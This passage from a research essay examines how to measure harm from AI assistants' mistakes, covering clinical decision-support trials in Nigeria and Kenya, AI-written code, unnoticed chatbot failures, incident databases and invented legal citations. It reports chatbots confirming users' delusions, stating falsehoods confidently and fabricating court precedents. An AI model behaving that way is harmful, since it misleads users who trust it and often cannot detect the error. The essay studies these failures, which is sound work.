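A better benchmark can account for the first two gaps, which would lower its score from 95% to a more realistic 64%. Testers would need to collect messages from real patients, let the conversations run, and mark what the model says, all of which they can do without knowing what the patient did next. The last 30 points depend on what the patient did next, so researchers can measure them only by watching people make decisions. Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the first two gaps "task assumptions"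 and those behind the last "outcome assumptions", and propose that benchmark designers state both.

The number of points assigned to each step depends on the order of the steps. A doctor's complete description leaves little to ask about, so putting it into a conversation might lower the score by only 2 points. If the researchers had made that change first, switching to patients' wording would then have lowered the score by 29 points instead of 12, and the total drop would still be 31.

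Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half the gap, but this estimate also depends on the order in which the losses are applied. Participants identified a relevant condition about 53% as often as the chatbots mentioned one. Applying that loss first would reduce 95% to 50.5%, a drop of 44.5 points, and leave only 16.5 points of the gap for wording and conversation.

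The shares in the last column are more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying them in any order gives 34%, provided each share stays the same when the other steps change. Improving uptake would probably help most. If users took up every correct suggestion, their success rate would rise from 34% to 64%. If no correct answers were lost in the conversations but users still took up only 53% of correct suggestions, it would rise to about 50%. The real uptake rate is probably below 53%, since some participants would have thought of the right condition without the chatbot.

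### Two clinics in Nigeria

People with medical training should be better at describing symptoms and judging suggestions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians who assess skin conditions, reports both effects named in its title. But it tested the physicians on a set of questions, and better answers don't guarantee better care.

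*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring care. At two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it, so the researchers had an unassisted and an assisted plan for the same patient.

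To compare the plans, the researchers had a physician at the clinic examine and treat every patient independently, then rate both plans without being told which was which. They also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. For 59 patients, academic physicians who had never met them also rated the plans from the written notes. The researchers chose these 59 because the physician at the clinic had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

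The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the assistant had improved their care in 95% of visits. The academic physicians also saw a clear improvement, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or none. Each cell in the table gives the share of unassisted plans with the problem, followed by the change in percentage points with assistance.

| Problem with the plan | Academic physicians, 59 patients | Clinic physicians, same 59 patients | Clinic physicians, 450 patients |
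|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4%, −15.8 | 93.2%, −3.6 | 64.2%, −0.9 |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50.0%, −12.5 | 90.5%, −5.0 | 52.4%, −1.8 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1%, −8.4 | 47.1%, −6.5 | 8.6%, −0.9 |

Only the academic physicians' changes were statistically significant. The group of 59 patients is too small to rule out a real improvement, and the clinic physicians' ratings are compatible with a drop in errors of up to about 13 points. Among the 450 patients, though, a drop of more than about 4 points is unlikely.

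The results for laboratory tests were similar. After reading the model's comments, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each came back positive. They also ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests. The assistance didn't significantly increase the number of real cases they tested for, or reduce the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for the three conditions. The extra urine tests might still be worthwhile, since each costs about 50 cents.

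Much of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more for these patients, and the academic physicians gave it more credit for this than the clinic physicians did. The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. But the clinic physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the medicine. Someone reading the notes can judge only whether the plan fits what the health worker wrote down, so a plan can look sensible but be wrong if the worker missed a symptom.

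The health workers couldn't reliably filter the advice either. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the clinic physician's, and health workers followed 37% of them. Another 35% would have moved the plan further away, and health workers followed 34% of those. In signal detection terms, that is a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.1, though this estimate depends on GPT-5's sorting of the suggestions and assumes the physician's plan was correct.

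They reported an error by the model in just 0.5% of visits, possibly because the system made them write an explanation. In a survey at the end, 56% agreed that the model had made errors, so their reports during visits would have been a poor way to count its mistakes.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call this kind of failure "proxy displacement", in which testers treat a convenient measure as the outcome they care about, without evidence that the two are correlated. In Kano, the convenient measures were the health workers' satisfaction and the academic physicians' ratings of the notes. Either measure would have made the assistant look much more useful than it did in the clinic physicians' assessments and the laboratory results. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such assistance is not yet a public health priority in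 low- and middle-income countries.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi, but uncertain benefits for patients

The best evidence against that conclusion comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the medical record during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal at each stage, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly assigned to half of the clinicians. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of its authors.

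Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved AI rated a sample of 5,666 notes. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14.

These are large improvements, and getting clinicians to act on the alerts seems to have mattered a lot. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Clinicians with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved about as often as the control group, for whom the software recorded alerts without displaying them. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. By the end, they left a red alert unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% in the control group. The model was the same throughout, though Penda had also made the tool faster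 and more reliable.

The main weakness is that the raters, like the academic physicians in Nigeria, saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the control group said they weren't feeling better. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients responded.

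A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes more carefully. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts then judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

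After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and only 90 AI patients, while another contributed 401 control patients and 1,088 AI patients. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether the tool helped patients.

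Reviewers again preferred the notes, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI. A news release, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), reports this improvement in its headline and the lack of a significant change in short-term patient outcomes in its first paragraph. But the trial also checked several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure, and found no significant improvement in them.

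Both Penda results could be right, because most errors don't make a patient's treatment fail within two weeks. The first study implies about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have caused a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial couldn't have detected an effect that small. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients. They report that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as death or hospitalisation would take more than 100,000 patients.

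The trial does set an upper limit. Even 13 fewer failures per 1,000 would mean that at most about 18% of the prevented errors would otherwise have led to a treatment failure within 14 days. This assumes the tool prevented as many errors in the trial as in the earlier study, but it may have prevented fewer because the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to use it. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and another 57.3% partly.

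A two-week follow-up will also miss some of the most important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart murmur a Penda clinician noticed during a visit in which she used AI Consult. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the harm might have appeared only months later. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, so a few cases like this could justify using it.

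Patients' reports aren't a perfect measure of harm either. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients may want an antibiotic they don't need and be satisfied when they get it. An evaluator who treated visits to other clinics as a sign of bad care would have rewarded overprescribing.

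### Faulty changes to software

Software companies can follow mistakes further than most clinics can, because they keep a record of every change to their code. Developers submit changes as pull requests, and if a change causes trouble, they can revert it (undo it with another change). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

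The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment. Since the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Even so, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%, and may have caught many of the faults that people would have found.

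This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It suggests that people can check much less of an assistant's work without a large rise in the rate of visible failures, at least where other safeguards exist. But a steady rate means more failures when output grows. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer increased 1.4 times while all pull requests increased 1.8 times. The company's customers may have encountered more faults, even if each change was no more likely to be faulty.

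Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, at 2.6 times. That could mean AI-written code contained more bugs, or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, but developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The share of reverts is itself a proxy. It misses faults that developers fix without undoing the original change, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. It also counts a mistake only after someone notices it and traces it to a particular change, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

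## What conversation records show about unnoticed failures

In experiments with planted errors, researchers know which answers are wrong, but the participants know they are in a study. Records of real conversations come from people who asked questions for their own reasons. Nobody noted which answers were wrong or what the users thought of them, so researchers have to work out both from the text.

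### Signs that a user noticed

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for four signs of dissatisfaction in users' replies: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. Other researchers also treat it as a sign of dissatisfaction when users stop replying.

Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, little of it positive. Two of them agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none, so it would count about 59% of the true number.

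A request for changes doesn't always mean the answer was wrong. Someone may ask for a pasta recipe and mention only after getting one that it has to be vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort negative feedback from real conversations. The model classified only 48% of it as raising a point that would apply to everyone asking the same question. Praise can mislead too, since Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

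### A hundred thousand ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, applied this approach to 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, dated April 2023 to May 2024. They used AI models to label whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. A failure is "visible" if the user reacted and "invisible" if not, and "mixed" conversations contain both kinds.

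| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | – |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

The models also sorted the invisible failures into types, and one conversation could fall under several types. The first three types in the table below were the most common, and each occurred more often than all visible failures combined. The examples in the table are invented.

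| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without getting what they needed | A user with a broken printer gets generic advice and never writes again |
| Silent mismatch | The chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question | A user wants a report's criticisms of a policy and gets a summary of the whole report |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with confidence, and the user accepts it | A user gets the wrong deadline for a tax appeal and says thanks |
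| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal | A request for a weekly budget turns into general advice about saving |
| Death spiral | The chatbot keeps repeating itself despite corrections | A user reports three times that a formula fails and gets the same formula back |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses itself without saying so | It calls a plant safe for cats and later calls it poisonous |
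| Partial recovery | A correction solves only part of the problem | The chatbot fixes a date in an itinerary but not the bookings that depend on it |

Only the confidence trap necessarily involves a false statement that the user believes, so the 63% of conversations with a failure is not an error rate in use. The signs of trouble that the models flagged included answering without first asking a clarifying question (39.5% of a sample of 2,000 original answers) and giving more than the user had asked for (17.2%). Many users wouldn't mind either one, though neither was enough by itself to make a conversation a failure.

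### How far to trust the labels

To label the conversations, three models first tagged each one for 63 possible signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose the final label from a summary of those tags, without seeing the conversation. GPT-5.4 also did this second step for 10,000 of the conversations, and its labels matched Claude's 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84.

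The published figures work out to the models giving the same label to about 88% of conversations. The 94% is higher because it appears to be an average over four yes-or-no decisions, one for each label. When two models choose different labels for a conversation, they still agree on two of those four decisions.

Both models also worked from the same summary, so a mistaken tag could lead both to the same error. When the models read the conversations instead of the summary, kappa fell to 0.62, and they gave only about 71% of conversations the same label. For the walkaway, the most common type, kappa was 0.16, barely better than chance.

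The labelling models' answers agreed more closely on what users did than on whether the chatbot was wrong. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a user had corrected the chatbot and 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error. Potts and Sudhof argue that their labelling models can reliably detect the old ChatGPT models' failures because they are much more capable. That is plausible, but the kappa figures compare the labelling models with each other, not with people who checked the facts.

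### Why silence is weak evidence

The labels also don't separate failures that users missed from failures they noticed but didn't react to in the conversation, a distinction needed to estimate harm. A failure counts as invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it", so someone who spots a false date and opens a search engine gets the same label as someone who believes the date. If the labels are right, users reacted to at least one failure in 21% of the failed conversations, so the share in which they noticed one is at least 21% and could be much higher.

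In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message, so the record couldn't contain a reaction. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell from 79% to 50%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the invisible failures came from single-message conversations. That proportion is a little over half when estimated from a separate sample of 2,000 single-message conversations, 41.7% of which failed. The two estimates differ considerably, but in both, single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures.

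The 50% figure doesn't accurately measure how often people notice failures either. People who notice a problem have a reason to write again, so they are probably overrepresented in longer conversations. But even a long conversation ends with an answer that got no reply, so the record doesn't show whether the person noticed a problem with that answer.

People often don't mention the shortcomings they notice. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, had 146 people plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with a chatbot, in 2,124 conversations. Users gave no explicit feedback in 72% of the conversations and negative or mixed feedback in 3.3%. But in questionnaires afterwards, they gave the advice less than full marks for practicality in 41% of conversations. Most of those ratings were for partly usable advice, so users weren't necessarily reporting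 errors. Still, someone who read only their replies would have missed most of their reservations.

### Asking users how it went

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by collecting the user's verdict along with the conversation. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for this purpose, described in *MonitrLLM*, and had students at an American university try it for two weeks. The students chose which of their ChatGPT conversations to submit, described what they had wanted and how it went, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one.

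By that standard, 45 of 194 conversations (23%) failed. The failure rate was 30% in conversations with follow-up messages and 12% in those without. So in about nine of the 45 failures, the student noticed a problem but sent no further message. The WildChat study would have counted all nine as invisible.

After a long coding session, one student wrote, "I felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped." A conversation like that can look like a walkaway, even though the user knew the chatbot had failed.

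Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is more often a sign of difficulty than of engagement. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages, and successful ones averaged 3.1. Harder tasks might explain both the length and the failures, but a company that treats longer conversations as a success may still be counting people who are struggling.

Satisfaction ratings did not reflect many of the problems. They averaged 4.19 out of 5, and one student rated a conversation 4 after sending 16 follow-up messages and finding that about 10% of what the chatbot wrote was inaccurate.

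This method can't detect errors that users missed. Only seven of the failures involved factual errors, a count that Ojewale and colleagues consider a lower bound. The students submitted conversations they thought worth reflecting on, so the 23.1% isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. To measure the noticing rate, researchers could have experts check the answers in a random sample of conversations, then compare the errors the experts find with the ones users mention when asked.

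### The rerun on newer models

The WildChat answers come from very old models, so Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the single-message prompts to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original models to less than 10% with the newer ones. The great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The rerun shows a drop in failures, but it can't show whether people notice the newer models' failures, because no users read the new answers. Simulated users wouldn't have solved this problem. In the planning study by Wang and colleagues, language models playing the user gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people.

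The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because the labelling models were judging their own answers or those of similar models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well a model could choose between a revision that fixed an error and one that didn't. It chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72% for errors it could fix only with a user's feedback. If a model is also worse at recognising the kinds of errors it makes, it will miss more failures in its own answers than in those of an older model.

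### Whether skilled users notice more

In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) asked whether skilled chatbot users get different results. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each user's skill. Like most of their analysis, the table leaves out two large groups of unusual conversations. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

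| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Failures that were invisible | 22.1% | 85.6% |
| Failures that were mixed | 19% | 2% |
| All conversations with an invisible or mixed failure | 26% | 21% |

Skilled users had more failures, apparently because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. After adjusting for complexity, conversation length and topic, Potts and Sudhof found that more skilled users had fewer failures, and that the failures they did have were more often visible.

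They read this as a reason to engage actively with a chatbot instead of accepting its answers. But judging by the last row of the table, skilled users weren't better protected in absolute terms. They didn't react to at least one failure in 26% of their conversations, a slightly higher share than for the least skilled users.

The method also partly builds in the link between skill and visible failures. The model rated users' skill from the same conversations, counting refining answers over several messages among the signs of skill and passive acceptance against the user. Someone who corrects the chatbot therefore looks more skilled and also makes the failure visible. An expert who immediately sees that an answer is useless and leaves may look like a passive novice. Testing users' skill before they start chatting would avoid this problem.

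### What complaints can measure

Many companies rely on users to report bad answers, for example with a thumbs-down button. These reports help find specific faults, including ones that automated checks miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, the stronger of two models resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it.

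A judge model then compared the two revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time. That figure is uncertain because a model also decided which complaints were resolved, and its decisions agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). For errors the researchers had inserted, agreement was much better (kappa 0.81), but the judge still preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time.

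Complaints are much less useful for measuring how much harm an assistant does:

complaints = number of uses × error rate in use × noticing rate × share of noticed errors that users report

If users notice fewer of an assistant's errors, complaints fall and unnoticed errors rise. In this invented example, a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, but they are harder to spot. Users report 5% of the errors they notice with either model.

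| Per 100,000 answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Noticed | 3,000 (60%) | 1,200 (30%) |
| Complaints | 150 | 60 |
| Unnoticed | 2,000 | 2,800 |

A product team that tracked only complaints would see a 60% improvement. But if people are as likely as before to act on an unnoticed error, and the results are as bad on average, harm has risen by 40%. A test set built from errors that users flagged, like OpenAI's, also misses errors that users don't notice.

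The team could detect this by checking a random sample of answers, whether or not anyone had complained. Here the check would show that users reported 3% of the old model's errors and 1.5% of the new one's. Either fewer users are noticing errors or fewer are reporting the ones they notice, and the team could survey a random sample of users to find out which.

### Harmful conversations that users liked

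The people worst affected by an assistant's mistakes may give it good ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", in which an assistant leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. Claude models rated how likely each conversation was to have this effect, then searched those rated moderate or severe for signs that it had happened.

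| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In severe cases of distorted belief, Claude confirmed a user's delusions or supplied made-up information. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships. Most of these users showed no regret. In cases of distorted action, people typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it.

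These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would be about 76,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, because users who later regret something may never tell the chatbot. False alarms, however, could make the measured rates too high. The labelling model's ratings were within one severity level of a person's more than 95% of the time, which isn't very precise for such rare events. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, so if the model mislabelled a tenth of those as severe, those errors would make up over half of the severe cases.

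The researchers analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was below average only where there were signs of distorted judgements or actions, which is unsurprising because those signs often included regret.

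Anthropic cautions in its summary of the research that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and tend to rate conversations that stand out. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason is that better models gave people fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation made up a larger share of those rated. A company that tracked only this share could wrongly conclude that a problem was growing.

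Training on users' approval could also make such conversations more common, since users rate them highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, then used the model to select the best answer to each prompt. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so selecting by score had little effect on the behavior.

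## Counting harm from incident reports, court records and surveys

Conversation records end when the user stops typing, so they rarely show whether anyone was harmed. Incident databases, court records and surveys record harm that someone has noticed and blamed on an AI system. They are good evidence of what kinds of harm occur and how severe it can be, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because they miss most harm.

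### From a harm to a database entry

If an assistant's mistakes harm 10,000 people in a year, a public incident database will include only the cases that someone notices, traces to the assistant and reports, and that the database's editors accept.

| Step | Chance | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Suffers harm | – | 10,000 |
| Notices the harm | 40% | 4,000 |
| Traces it to the assistant | 50% | 2,000 |
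| Reports it where editors will see it | 5% | 100 |
| Editors accept the report | 20% | 20 |

The database gains one entry for every 500 people harmed, even though no single step is very unlikely. (Noticing here means noticing the harm afterwards, so it isn't the noticing rate in the formula.) The chances also depend on how severe the harm is. A death may lead to a lawsuit and news stories, but a wasted afternoon won't, so the average harm in the database is much more severe than the average harm overall.

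Suppose that people use the assistant twice as much the next year and that it does a quarter less harm per use, so that it harms 15,000 people. If journalists also become more interested and the chance of a report rises from 5% to 10%, the database gains 60 entries, three times as many as the year before, even though each use has become safer.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate trends from incomplete incident counts. An analyst first fixes a question of the form "among these people, in this situation, how many of these events per year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. If a database records the same share of harm in both periods, that share cancels out when calculating growth, so the trend can be right even when both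 counts are far too low.

The share may change, though. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing pressures on the best-known database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each incident becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The paper treats the second pressure as probably much stronger.

Deciding what counts as one incident can matter even more. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests, so nearly all the cases must come from the other three. Those three are based on broader statements, such as one from OpenAI about its users. Entries rose sixfold and cases rose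 at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure is a believable estimate of how much the harm grew.

### What the incident databases hold

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. Booth (2026), a TIME reporter, writes that its reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts incidents at fewer than 100 a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. By the end of July 2026, the database's numbering had reached 1,618.

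The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three months before that. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, enough to account for more than a third of the latest increase. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier ones. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

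Most of the entries have little to do with an assistant's mistakes. The two largest groups in the same batch were scams (27) and political influence operations (25), in which people use AI to deceive others. Another 19 concerned errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, and 11 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues searched the database for overreliance, which they defined for this purpose as relying on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. They had three language models classify 1,339 incidents by title and description, and counted only those that all three labeled as overreliance. This left 147 incidents, or 11%.

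One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78 (kappa 0.53). The researcher judged that about 30% of the incidents the models had labelled as overreliance were mislabelled, and that about 17% of those they had rejected did involve overreliance. Because the models rejected far more incidents than they accepted, wrong rejections affect the total more. Applying both rates to the whole database gives about 310 incidents, or 23%, roughly twice the published number. This estimate is rough because it rests on one person's judgement, and because the description of the sample (half labelled positive) doesn't match the reported results (37% positive). Ibrahim and colleagues present the labels as suitable for describing trends, not for stronger claims about rates.

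Other databases are larger, mainly because they have different rules for entry. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them and counted 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from a monitor that groups news stories automatically and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor listed about 17,600 entries that month, but it includes hazards that have harmed nobody, and the paper removed those and merged duplicates. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

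The companies that build and deploy AI systems reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Databases of incidents therefore depend almost entirely on outsiders discovering them. *The Agent Incident Registry*, a 2026 catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that none of its counts estimates how common such failures are. People seldom publish cases in which a safeguard worked, and an event gets one record however many victims it had. The number of genuine harms in a database is still a minimum for the true number.

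### Invented citations in court

Fabricated court citations are the best-documented mistakes AI assistants make. Lawyers and people representing themselves ask an assistant for precedents, and it sometimes invents them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such inventions. He includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

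Charlotin's count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712. A running total can't show whether new cases are slowing. Robert reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the number of cases large.

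Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases, because the latest quarters are probably the least complete. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, about 230 more than he had found by the end of 2025.

People seem to be using AI more, which would make a real decline more impressive. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints filed in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. This measure of exposure is shaky, because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate using filings from Charlotin's database, which may not resemble the work of people who use AI carefully.

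Invented court cases are caught more often than most errors because the other side has a reason to look them up and can do so in minutes. Many people still miss them. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot their opponents' fake citations. Some also get past the person deciding the case. Charlotin lists a Québec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator relied on nonexistent authorities.

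UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also points out that the public sees only cases in which someone got caught and the court wrote about it. Counts of those cases differ too. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797.

If we knew the overlap between two such lists, we could estimate how many decisions both had missed. Ecologists count animals this way: total ≈ first count × second count ÷ number on both lists. If 700 decisions were on both the Lexis and Westlaw lists, the estimate would be 889 × 797 ÷ 700, or about 1,012. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a decision more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here because a prominent case is easy for everyone to find, so the estimate would be too low. It would also miss every fake citation that no court discussed.

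A real precedent that the assistant has misread is much harder to catch than an invented one, because looking it up confirms that it exists. Charlotin does record misrepresented cases, but someone has to read the precedent closely to find one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, Charlotin's count will fall faster than the harm does.

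Lawyers must be getting far more wrong answers from AI than courts mention. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that search a database before answering. The tools have changed since, so the rates may now be much lower. But even a tenth of those rates would mean one wrong answer in every 30 to 60, and Hicks cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work. Lawyers presumably discard most of the wrong answers before filing, but court records can't show whether they do.

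The records also don't show whether lawyers or people representing themselves make mistakes more often. About 60% of Charlotin's American cases involved people representing themselves, and 40% involved lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of his British entries as people representing themselves and 18% as lawyers, though his list includes suspected and disputed cases. He cautions that these shares don't establish which group errs more often, which would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

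Penalties are only a rough guide to how severe the harm was. In Charlotin's entries from late April and early May 2026, many people representing themselves received only a warning, while the financial penalties listed for American lawyers ranged from $1,000 to $17,200. These sums reflect how seriously the court took the misconduct. They leave out what the opponent spent checking the brief and what a client lost if the court threw it out.

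### Counting errors that nobody reported

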